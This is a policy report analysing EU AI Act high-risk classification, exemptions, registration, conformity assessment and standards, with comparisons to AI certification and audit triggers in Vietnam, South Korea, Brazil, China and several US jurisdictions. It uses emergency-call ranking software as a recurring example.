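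The comparison is imperfect because an applicant can resubmit the form, while an emergency caller may lose consciousness, and a missed flag could be fatal. But the four conditions depend on the system's task and its influence on the decision, and the Commission adds no test of the consequences of failure. The filter can therefore exempt a system whose failure would be serious.

The urgency ranker meets none of the conditions. Its task is not narrowly procedural, because it scores calls, and it is not preparatory, because it evaluates the particular case. It runs before the dispatcher decides, so there is no completed human work for it to improve or review. It probably also profiles some callers, since it estimates their state of health from what they say, and profiling alone would rule out the filter.

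If the company sold the three versions as separate modules that work together, the whole package would be high-risk. That includes the transcriber, because a misheard word could change a caller's place in the queue. The same transcriber would not be high-risk if the company sold it on its own to a control room that ranks calls by hand.

### Documenting and registering an exemption

A provider that relies on the filter must document its assessment before release and show it to the authorities on request. The European Commission expects the document to cover the system's intended purpose, the listed use it falls under, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register itself and the system in the EU database before release, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page.

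The 2026 amendment removed two items from the registration entry: a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and a list of the member states where it was available. Both appear in the original wording, which Mishcon de Reya reproduce. Under the current version, on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, providers must still give their name and contact details, the system's trade name, intended purpose and status, and the condition they rely on. A reader of the address checker's entry could see that its provider considers it to perform a narrow procedural task, but could not see the provider's reasons.

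Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the database that the public cannot see. They do not even include the condition. (Article 49(4) still asks for the list of member states in these entries, although the amendment deleted that item, which looks like a drafting oversight.)

Under Article 49, providers register high-risk infrastructure systems at national level rather than in the EU database. The article makes no such exception for infrastructure systems that are exempt from high-risk classification, so, read literally, it requires providers to register these less sensitive systems in the EU database.

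A provider that concludes that its system's use falls outside Annex III has no duty to document its reasoning under Article 6(4) or to register. The company with the address checker therefore has an incentive to argue that point 5(d) doesn't cover the checker, instead of admitting that it does and claiming the exemption. Registering would be more cautious and would take little effort.

### Should providers decide that they are exempt?

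No authority has to approve an exemption before release. A valid exemption frees the provider from all the requirements for high-risk systems, and its customers from the duties of deployers. If the provider claims an exemption wrongly, a system that should have gone through a conformity assessment reaches the market without one.

There are reasonable arguments for letting providers decide whether their systems are high-risk. Annex III describes uses broadly enough to cover a tool that files visa documents into folders, and a full assessment of such a tool would protect nobody. The provider knows best what its system does. Requiring prior approval would also create a backlog at the authorities, which started work late in several member states. And since providers assess most of the high-risk systems in Annex III themselves, it would be odd to require outside approval only for systems they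 claim are less risky.

The obvious objection is that the provider profits from deciding that its own system is exempt, and words such as "narrow" and "preparatory" leave room for a generous reading. A provider that claims the exemption writes a much shorter document, which no one outside the company might ever read, whereas one that does its own conformity assessment must at least test the system and produce a full technical file.

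The checks mostly happen after release. Under Article 80, market surveillance authorities can examine whether a provider has classified its system correctly and order the provider to comply. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules. The European Commission encourages buyers to look up exemptions in the database. A control room could go further and ask to see the full assessment before signing a contract. It is well placed to judge the assessment because it knows how its dispatchers would use the software.

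The registration entry matters because it shows authorities, buyers and journalists where to look. In the preamble to the amendment (Future of Life Institute copy), the legislators call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They justify the shorter entry as a saving for providers, proportionate to the low risk of exempt systems, and note that authorities can still request the full assessment.

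That reasoning assumes that the provider has classified the system correctly, which the entry should help others check. The saving is also small, since the provider must still record its reasons for the authorities, and publishing them might require little more than another review by the company's lawyers. Letting providers make the first decision seems sensible, but removing the public summary of their reasons looks like a mistake.

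The amendment's revised Article 77 may partly make up for this. It lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. This seems to include the assessments of exempt systems, though an equality body still has to suspect a problem before it has a reason to ask.

### How the Commission can change the list

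The list of uses in Annex III is exhaustive, but the Commission can change it without a new law. Article 112 requires it to review the list every year, and Article 7 lets it add, amend or remove uses through delegated acts.

The Commission can add a use only if it shows that the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already on the list. According to the draft, point 2 does not cover hydrogen or oil supply. The Commission could in principle add safety components for hydrogen networks, for example, because critical infrastructure is already one of the areas. Adding a ninth area would require an ordinary amendment by Parliament and the Council.

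The Commission can remove a use from the list only if it shows that the systems concerned no longer pose a significant risk and that the removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The emergency-call entry would be hard to remove. Even if software for ranking calls became very accurate, a rare mistake could still kill someone, and some of that accuracy might be due to the requirements that removal would lift.

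The Commission can also change the filter. According to the European Commission's text of Article 6, it may loosen the filter by adding or modifying conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must tighten the filter by deleting a condition if there is similar evidence that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection.

Parliament and the Council can each block any of these changes. Under the amended Article 97, either has three months to object to a delegated act, or six if one of them asks for an extension, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. That power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

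## What triggers certification or outside audit beyond the EU

Outside the EU, few AI laws require an independent body to certify a system before anyone may use it. More often, the law makes companies assess their own systems, file documents with the state, or publish an audit. These duties can depend on what the system is for, whether it serves the public, how much it influences a decision, or how much computing power went into training it.

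### Listed uses

Vietnam has the clearest certification duty. Its *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (LuatVietnam, 2025) took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 13 requires every high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before it goes into service and again after any significant change. The prime minister decides which systems need certification by a registered or recognised body. For the others, providers may assess the systems themselves or hire such a body.

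The prime minister's list has applied since 15 August 2026. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has 46 entries in six sectors, and only six of them need certification:

- four kinds of system in ethnic and religious affairs, which make final decisions on who qualifies for ethnic policies, cut off benefits on suspicion of fraud, allocate public money or support, or infer people's ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes;
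- robots that treat a patient's body without a health professional confirming each adjustment;
- large-scale biometric identification for deciding public-interest civil cases.

Providers can assess the other 40 themselves, including all 31 transport entries, among them AI that keeps aircraft apart without a controller's approval. It seems strange that an air traffic system doesn't need an outside certifier when a benefits system does. Aviation authorities may already examine such systems under their own rules, since two entries mention type certification, but the decision contains no explanation.

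The two healthcare entries also overlap. One lets providers assess surgical robots themselves, including fully autonomous ones, while the other requires certification for robots that treat patients without step-by-step confirmation. A fully autonomous surgical robot appears to fit both, so a cautious provider would have it certified.

Many entries on Vietnam's high-risk list apply only if no person reviews the system's output, according to *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. For example, software that approves large loans by itself is on the list, but it is not if a credit officer must independently approve each loan. In the EU, having a human decision-maker does not take a system off the high-risk list. Vietnam's approach rewards companies for keeping people involved, which is good if those people check the output,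 but it also gives companies a reason to appoint someone who approves everything.

Providers have a lot to gain from keeping their systems off the list. Tilleke & Gibbins read the rules as applying the high-risk duties only to listed systems, and those duties include liability for damage even when the provider has fully complied. Providers still classify their own systems under Article 10 of the law and must notify the science ministry of any that are medium- or high-risk. The ministry can order a new classification if an inspection finds an error.

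As of December 2026, Vietnam's transition periods are still running. Systems in healthcare, education and finance that were already operating when the list of high-risk systems took effect have until 1 September 2027 to comply, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). Older systems in other sectors, and any system launched within six months of the list taking effect, must comply by 1 March 2027. Vietnam's first certification deadline falls nine months before the EU's rules for Annex III start to apply.

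South Korea also lists high-stakes uses of AI, but it only encourages certification. Its AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, has applied since 22 January 2026. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines "high-impact AI" as AI that can significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area such as energy, healthcare, transport, loan assessment or certain public decisions. The government can add areas by decree.

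South Korea's AI Act imposes only a weak duty to seek certification, so a company can lawfully sell a high-impact system that nobody outside has examined. ECIPE's *Korea’s New AI Law*, from a trade-policy think tank, reports that the Act only asks companies to try to have their high-impact systems checked and certified beforehand. Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification" in the official translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026). ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a US think tank, describes that support as including information, administrative help and money for smaller firms.

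The Act requires a company to assess for itself, before release, whether its system is high-impact. The company may ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. If the system is high-impact, the company needs a risk management plan, human oversight, user protection, explanations where technically feasible, and records of these measures.

Under the Act, companies "shall endeavor" to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. According to *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, this wording means that the assessment is not mandatory. But public bodies must give preference to assessed products when they buy high-impact AI, which may matter more than any fine to a company that sells only to public bodies.

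The fines are small, at no more than 30 million won (about $21,000). If a company neglects its risk management, the ministry must first order it to fix the problem and can fine it only for ignoring that order, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The government proposed a grace period for companies in a September 2025 draft, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, and then decided to hold off on fines for at least the first year.

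Brazil's bill 2338/2023 would create another list, but it is not yet law. The Senate approved it unanimously on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies planned to vote on 27 May 2026 but did not, and it had set no new date by late August, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would wait until after the October elections.

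The AI bill passed by Brazil's Senate treats medical diagnosis, border control and emergency management as high-risk, according to Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*. Companies would mainly have to carry out an impact assessment, a form of self-assessment. The Senate left social media algorithms off the high-risk list, which caused controversy. The omission illustrates a general weakness of such lists, since an industry can lobby to have its product removed.

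### Filing with the state

In China, the main trigger is a service's potential to shape public opinion or mobilise people. Rules from 2022 on recommendation algorithms and from 2023 on generative AI require providers of such services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator. Chatbots for the general public are the typical case. The 2023 rules do not cover generative AI that an organisation develops or uses without offering it to the public in China.

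This is formally self-assessment plus registration, but the regulator examines large public chatbots before they launch and can hold them back, so in practice it is closer to approval by a public authority.

The assessment mainly covers the content of a model's answers. Under a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, providers should test a model on at least 1,000 sampled questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. This threshold is more specific than the EU's "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so a chatbot could pass and still give poor medical advice.

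China may extend its rules beyond content. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could apply to systems the public never sees, such as software that runs a factory or a hospital ward. This is still a plan, and companies cannot tell from it whether they will need an outside assessor.

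### Influence on a decision

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outside audit, which is rare among AI laws. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

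The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If a tool only selects or rejects people, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For example, if a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

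The employer needs an audit only if it uses the tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, interprets this narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

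An employer that gives equal weight to the tool's score, an interview and a written test therefore needs no audit, but one that gives the score 34% and the others 33% each needs one. Few employers record their reasoning that precisely, and a recruiter who sees a low score may never invite the candidate to an interview.

In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 field study of the law by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool.

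The other 373 employers may have published no audit because they don't use such a tool, because they use one but consider it outside the law, or because they are ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, because an employer that decides it is exempt need not publish its reasons. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The study can't measure how many employers broke the law, but it shows that the law gives the public very little to check.

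*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a later audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, found much the same problem at the regulator. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

The 17 cases are only potential violations, so the true number could be lower. Even so, the gap suggests that the department did not check very thoroughly. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because a rejected applicant may never learn about the tool if the employer fails to give notice.

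Colorado's 2024 AI law used a broader version of this trigger. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a decision with a significant effect on someone's access to things such as a job, a loan, housing, healthcare or an essential government service. A substantial factor had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering its outcome. This definition would have covered the employer that weighs three criteria equally, because a low score could still keep someone from getting the job.

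Colorado's original 2024 law required deployers to run a risk management programme and carry out regular impact assessments themselves, but it did not require an outside audit. Legislators have since changed the law, first by postponing its effective date from February to 30 June 2026, so the 2024 wording is more useful for understanding how such a trigger works than for determining a company's current duties.

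Both laws cover new kinds of software without needing an updated list of technologies. Their weakness is that the company judges how much the software matters, and usually no one else knows. A regulator could reduce this problem by making companies register the tools they consider exempt, as the EU does with its filter. It would be simpler to require an audit whenever a tool scores applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the score.

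### Computing power and capability

Some laws apply to a model because of the amount of computation used to train it, whatever it is later used for. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Performing that many would take 10,000 chips about 116 days if each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, and only a few companies can afford this.

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and uses this threshold. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. As signed, both laws rely on self-assessment, publication and reporting, and neither requires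 a certificate or an outside audit.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered large, expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings, but left out smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

South Korea's Act also has a compute trigger. Companies must manage the risks of systems above the threshold and send the results to the ministry, which amounts to self-assessment. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes a draft decree under which a system above the 10²⁶ threshold must also meet criteria that the science minister sets according to the state of the technology and the degree of risk. If a system meets this test and is also high-impact, both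 sets of duties apply.

ITIF argues that compute is a poor test because it measures what went into a model rather than what the model does in a hospital or a bank. A threshold suited to language models may miss powerful vision models, and developers can greatly increase a model's impact with a little extra training. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date as methods become more efficient. ITIF proposes that South Korea's AI safety institute test systems after release instead.

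Most of these objections are sound, but developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, and that figure is hard to dispute. This advantage matters more in light of New York City's experience. Testing after release comes too late if a model is dangerous as soon as people can use it. Compute seems reasonable for deciding which developers a regulator should look at first, but unsuitable for deciding whether a particular system is safe to use.

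Licensing would go further by requiring developers to get the government's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested licensing to the US Senate in May 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would instead bar developers from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

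Supporters of licensing argue that some harms would be too large or too quick to correct afterwards. The main objection is that established companies could handle a licensing process more easily than new ones, and might influence its rules. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues discuss licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and acknowledge the risk that industry could capture the regulator. Nobody has yet settled which test results would justify refusing a licence, which a licensing body would need to know.

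The US government has so far chosen a voluntary agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These steps implement an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September. A company's signature triggers the audit, so a competitor with an equally capable model can avoid it by not signing.

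Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first auditors may start work before they know which standards to audit against. A company can also hire an auditor and still fail the audit, and a voluntary accord gives no one a legal right to stop a release if the auditor finds a problem.

### The emergency-call software under each trigger

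Suppose the company selling the urgency-ranking software wants to offer it outside the EU, and a dispatcher still sees the ranking and can change it. The table leaves out medical-device rules, such as US device clearance, which could apply separately.

| Trigger | Law or proposal | Does it cover the software? | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed use | Vietnam's AI law | No, the list has no entry for emergency calls | No certification |
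| Listed use | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably, as part of healthcare services | Self-assessment; certification encouraged |
| Listed use | Brazil's bill 2338/2023 | Apparently, as emergency management | Self-assessment, if the bill becomes law |
| Public influence | China's algorithm and generative AI rules | Probably not, since only control-room staff use it | No filing |
| Influence on a decision | New York City's Local Law 144 | No, it covers only hiring and promotion | No audit |
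| Influence on a decision | Colorado's original 2024 law | Probably, as a substantial factor in access to an essential service | Self-assessment by the control room |
| Computing power | California's and New York's frontier-model laws | No, unless the company trained a frontier model itself | Nothing for the software |
| Voluntary signature | White House accord | No, unless the company is a signatory | Nothing for the software; the accord concerns the signatory's safety work |

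None of these would make an outside body certify the software.

Lists are the easiest trigger to apply, because a provider can usually tell whether its product is listed. But they omit whatever their drafters didn't think of. Vietnam's list has separate entries for aircraft refuelling and the allocation of boarding gates, but none for ambulance dispatch. Adding one might not help if the government used its common condition that no person approves the output, since software would be excluded whenever a dispatcher approved its decisions.

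South Korea's list is broader and less clear. Sending an ambulance seems to count as a healthcare service, unlike sending a fire engine, and the entry on public decisions gives examples such as checking people's qualifications. The company could ask the ministry to confirm the classification. According to ITIF, a draft of the decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer, with more time for complex cases.

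China's trigger applies to services that reach millions of people, even those whose mistakes are minor, but not to specialised tools that only professionals use, however dangerous a failure would be.

A test of influence suits the software better, because the ranking affects who gets help first, but the wording of the test matters. If a city applied New York's hiring test to emergency calls, the control room could say that its dispatchers give the ranking no more weight than what the caller tells them. That might be true on a quiet afternoon, but a dispatcher with forty open cases may simply work down the list. A regulator would need to check the logs to see how often dispatchers changed the order and whether they did so less often when they were busy.

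Compute thresholds barely cover the call-ranking software, because its model can be small and its danger comes from where people use it. If the company built the software on another firm's frontier model, that firm would have to publish its safety framework, but these laws would not require it to check whether the software recognises a heart attack from a frightened caller's description.

In any of these places, a control room can ask for more than the law does, for example by making an independent test on its own past calls a condition of the contract. South Korea's rule on public procurement slightly encourages this, although the provider may have carried out the impact assessment itself.

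## Self-assessment or an outside assessor

The table shows who must assess a high-risk AI system under Article 43 of the AI Act.

| High-risk system | Condition | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 | None | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | The provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
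| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | Standards and specifications are missing, or the provider has not fully applied them | Annex VII | A notified body, or the market surveillance authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions |
| Product under Section A of Annex I | The product's law requires an outside assessor | The product law's procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | A notified body |
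| Product under Section A of Annex I | The product's law allows self-assessment if the maker applies standards, and the maker has also applied standards or specifications for all the AI Act's technical requirements | The product law's self-assessment | The maker |
| Product under Section B of Annex I | None in the AI Act | The sector's own procedure | Whoever the sector's law names |

Common specifications are the Commission's substitutes for missing harmonised standards. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, a biometrics provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part. If a system falls under both a Section A product law and Annex III, the product law's procedure applies.

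### What the two procedures involve

Under Annex VI, the provider first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements. Finally, it checks that its development process and its monitoring after release match the documentation. Annex VI doesn't require the people who do these checks to be independent of the team that built the system, although a sensible company would separate them.

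Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body, which examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. The body can ask for more evidence, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate for a limited period and carries out periodic audits. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. The provider must also declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and choosing the most lenient.

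The 2026 amendment brought the procedure for products closer to Annex VII. In the Future of Life Institute copy, Article 43(3) now also requires an assessment of the provider's quality management system and applies Annex VII's rules on periodic audits. A notified body that assesses a lift with AI-controlled doors will therefore have to examine both the lift and how the company manages its AI work.

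The urgency-ranking software for emergency calls falls under point 5 of Annex III, so the company that sells it uses internal control. The company doesn't need harmonised standards to use this procedure, and nobody outside the company has to see the evidence before release. As Article 43(2) is worded, the company could not choose Annex VII to reassure a cautious control room and could only commission a voluntary audit.

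If the software is a medical device, the assessment procedure in the EU's Medical Device Regulation takes priority over internal control. Under that regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs assessment by a notified body. A company that advertises its software as detecting cardiac arrest may therefore need an outside assessor, while a competitor that promises only to rank calls might not. The company should find out early whether its software needs this assessment, because a notified body may take many months to decide.

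### The AI Office's role and the emergency exemption

The amendment also changes who hires the assessor for systems that the AI Office supervises, which are mainly those built on the provider's own general-purpose model. Under the new Article 75(1e), the provider applies to the Commission, which passes the work to a notified body. The Commission can take the work back immediately if the body does it badly.

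Few systems are likely to go through this procedure. Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that can need an outside assessor, and national authorities keep responsibility for most AI in regulated products. A typical case might be an emotion-recognition tool that a large AI company builds on its own model before a full set of standards exists. The procedure is still worth watching because the provider no longer chooses its own assessor.

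It is unclear who should assess biometric software that such a company sells to the police. Article 43 makes the market surveillance authority the notified body for these systems, but Article 75(1e) puts the AI Office in charge and tells the Commission to use a designated notified body. The provider would need to ask both the market surveillance authority and the AI Office.

Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to authorise a system before the assessment is complete if there are exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authorisation applies only in that authority's country, for a limited time, while the assessment continues. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's technical requirements. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified.

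In still more urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system and request authorisation while using it or soon afterwards. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard its results.

If a flood tripled the number of calls to the control room just before the company finished its assessment, the authority could let the control room use the ranking software during the flood. This might save little time, because the authority would still have to satisfy itself that the ranking works, and the company was only waiting for its own staff. This exemption is more useful to a biometrics provider waiting for a notified body. It does not cover AI in Section A products, which have only the exemptions in their own laws.

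### What harmonised standards do, and which ones exist

The presumption of conformity "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Without a standard, the emergency-call company has to explain why it tested its software on 5,000 past calls and why it considers the error rate acceptable. If the company followed a cited standard that prescribed how to choose the calls and measure the errors, the authority would have to show that the software still breaks the law.

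The only such standard so far, EN 18286 on quality management, took about a year to get from draft to legal effect:

- In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC circulated the draft for comment and announced measures to speed up their work, as Prickett, in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, reported.
- They approved the standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July.
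- The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and it became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

A company that followed EN 18286 in August 2026, before the citation, had a useful manual but no legal advantage.

The emergency-call company can use EN 18286 for the first step of internal control, the check against Article 17. The standard doesn't specify how accurately the software must rank calls. It also doesn't allow a biometrics provider to assess its own system, because quality management is not among the technical requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says the standard "changes everything".

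The rest of the set includes drafts on risk management, logging and human oversight, and was still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Part of the delay seems to come from the quality of the drafts. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that about a dozen of its officials had reviewed the whole set in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

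The Commission said in the same reply that it was not planning common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would help providers that assess themselves, but it would not create a presumption of conformity or exempt a biometrics provider from Annex VII.

Providers cannot simply use an existing international standard instead. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible basis for Article 17 and rejected it, because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently and require a management system for different purposes. Broadly, ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act addresses risks to other people, which a company could neglect even if it managed the first kind well.

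Providers have one shortcut, which applies to cybersecurity. Under the amended Article 42, a high-risk system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and satisfies that law's relevant conditions. The provider must still address accuracy and robustness separately.

### Who writes the standards

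Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards that will settle much of what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means in practice. They do this in a joint committee, JTC 21, whose experts join through national standards bodies. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominated the work. It took the complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

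Outsiders can't easily check the charge of corporate dominance. According to the European Commission, the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence against the charge, since the independents could include consultants with corporate clients. A headcount also doesn't measure influence. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every drafting meeting, which few charities can afford.

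The Commission replies that the work needs people with technical and industrial experience, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also points out that companies do not lead all of the work. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU helps to pay for such participation. For example, the consumer organisation ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including work unrelated to AI.

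The Commission had seven officials registered as observers on the committee. They can warn the drafters that a text departs from the Act, but they have no vote and don't write the standards. The Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it, and Parliament or a member state can formally object to it afterwards. These checks should catch a standard that contradicts the law, but they are less likely to catch one that picks the cheapest of several defensible tests, because the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

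The dispute over secrecy depends on when a standard becomes law. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that these rulings apply only once it has cited a standard. It says that drafts and minutes can stay confidential, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. By the same reasoning, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October 2026, and anyone should be able to ask the Commission for a copy.

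The Court has not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, an April 2026 letter. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November. She found no maladministration, according to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to involve civil society more.

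But Anjinho also suggested non-binding ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026). Her finding clears the Commission but not the committee, because the Ombudsman has no power over private standards bodies.

The minutes would be useful because the public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on a draft, shows only the text the drafters chose, not what they rejected or who opposed it. If JTC 21 considered a stricter test for missed emergencies and dropped it, the control room's staff would probably want to know why.

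### Are there enough notified bodies?

The Commission's NANDO database lists every notified body and the laws and types of product it may assess. A biometrics provider should look for bodies whose designation includes the code for biometrics, because many of those listed under the AI Act could assess only lifts or medical devices. The provider should also ask each body how long its queue is, since the database does not show this.

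The single application introduced in 2026 should increase the supply of assessors by making it easier for existing product assessors to become designated under the AI Act. They can reuse documents from their earlier designations, and the authority that handles the product law normally handles the application. The resulting designation covers every Section A product law for which the assessor is already designated. An assessor may still have to go through two procedures if the product law does not provide for a single one.

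Existing product assessors have until 28 January 2028 to submit their applications, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to products. An authority may need longer than six months to decide.

The deadline does little to help biometrics providers, whose rules apply from 2 December 2027. They need assessors designated for biometrics, and a body that tests lifts doesn't have to expand into face recognition. If the technical standards are also late, a biometrics company could be legally required to hire an assessor but unable to find one available.

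The EU has already had too few assessors under another law, the Medical Device Regulation. It required manufacturers to have older devices reassessed under stricter rules, by notified bodies that also needed new designations. Because of the shortage, legislators extended the transition period in March 2023, from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. The AI Act requires outside assessors for fewer systems, but its assessors also have to learn a newer subject.

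### What an assessment costs

Cost estimates vary widely. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a figure of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, which it attributes to the Commission. The figure covers "certain" high-risk systems and includes only costs that a company would not have had without the Act. A company that already tests and documents its software properly should therefore pay less than one that starts from nothing.

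The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act gave lower cost estimates. It assumed an average high-risk system worth about €170,000 and estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. The range Mills reports would be 14% to 24% of that value. The two estimates may not cover the same expenses, so they don't prove that costs have risen, but a small company would be unwise to budget for the lower one.

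Much of the cost is the same however many customers the provider has. If the emergency-call company spends €40,400 and sells to twenty control rooms, it can recover the money by charging each about €2,000 extra. A start-up with one customer has to recover all of it from that customer. Article 62 of the Act reduces assessment fees for smaller companies, but this helps only those that need a notified body.

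### The dispute over self-assessment

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission argued that few people yet had experience auditing AI. It considered internal checks, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, a reasonable solution for a new and fast-moving field. The legislators agreed, and in the Act's preamble they limit outside assessment of stand-alone systems, at least at first, because professional certifiers are used to product safety and these systems pose different risks.

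Self-assessment also lets the provider repeat a check the day after an update. The provider has an incentive to comply, since it faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if it breaches its obligations, and an authority can take its system off the market.

The EU's data protection authorities were not persuaded, and in a joint opinion in June 2021 they called for outside assessment to be the general rule for high-risk AI. The emergency-call software illustrates their concern. The company chooses the test calls, sets the acceptable error rate and decides whether the software has passed, all while a customer is waiting for delivery. Even without lying, the team could produce too generous a result by excluding some recordings as "unrepresentative" because the callers were hard to understand.

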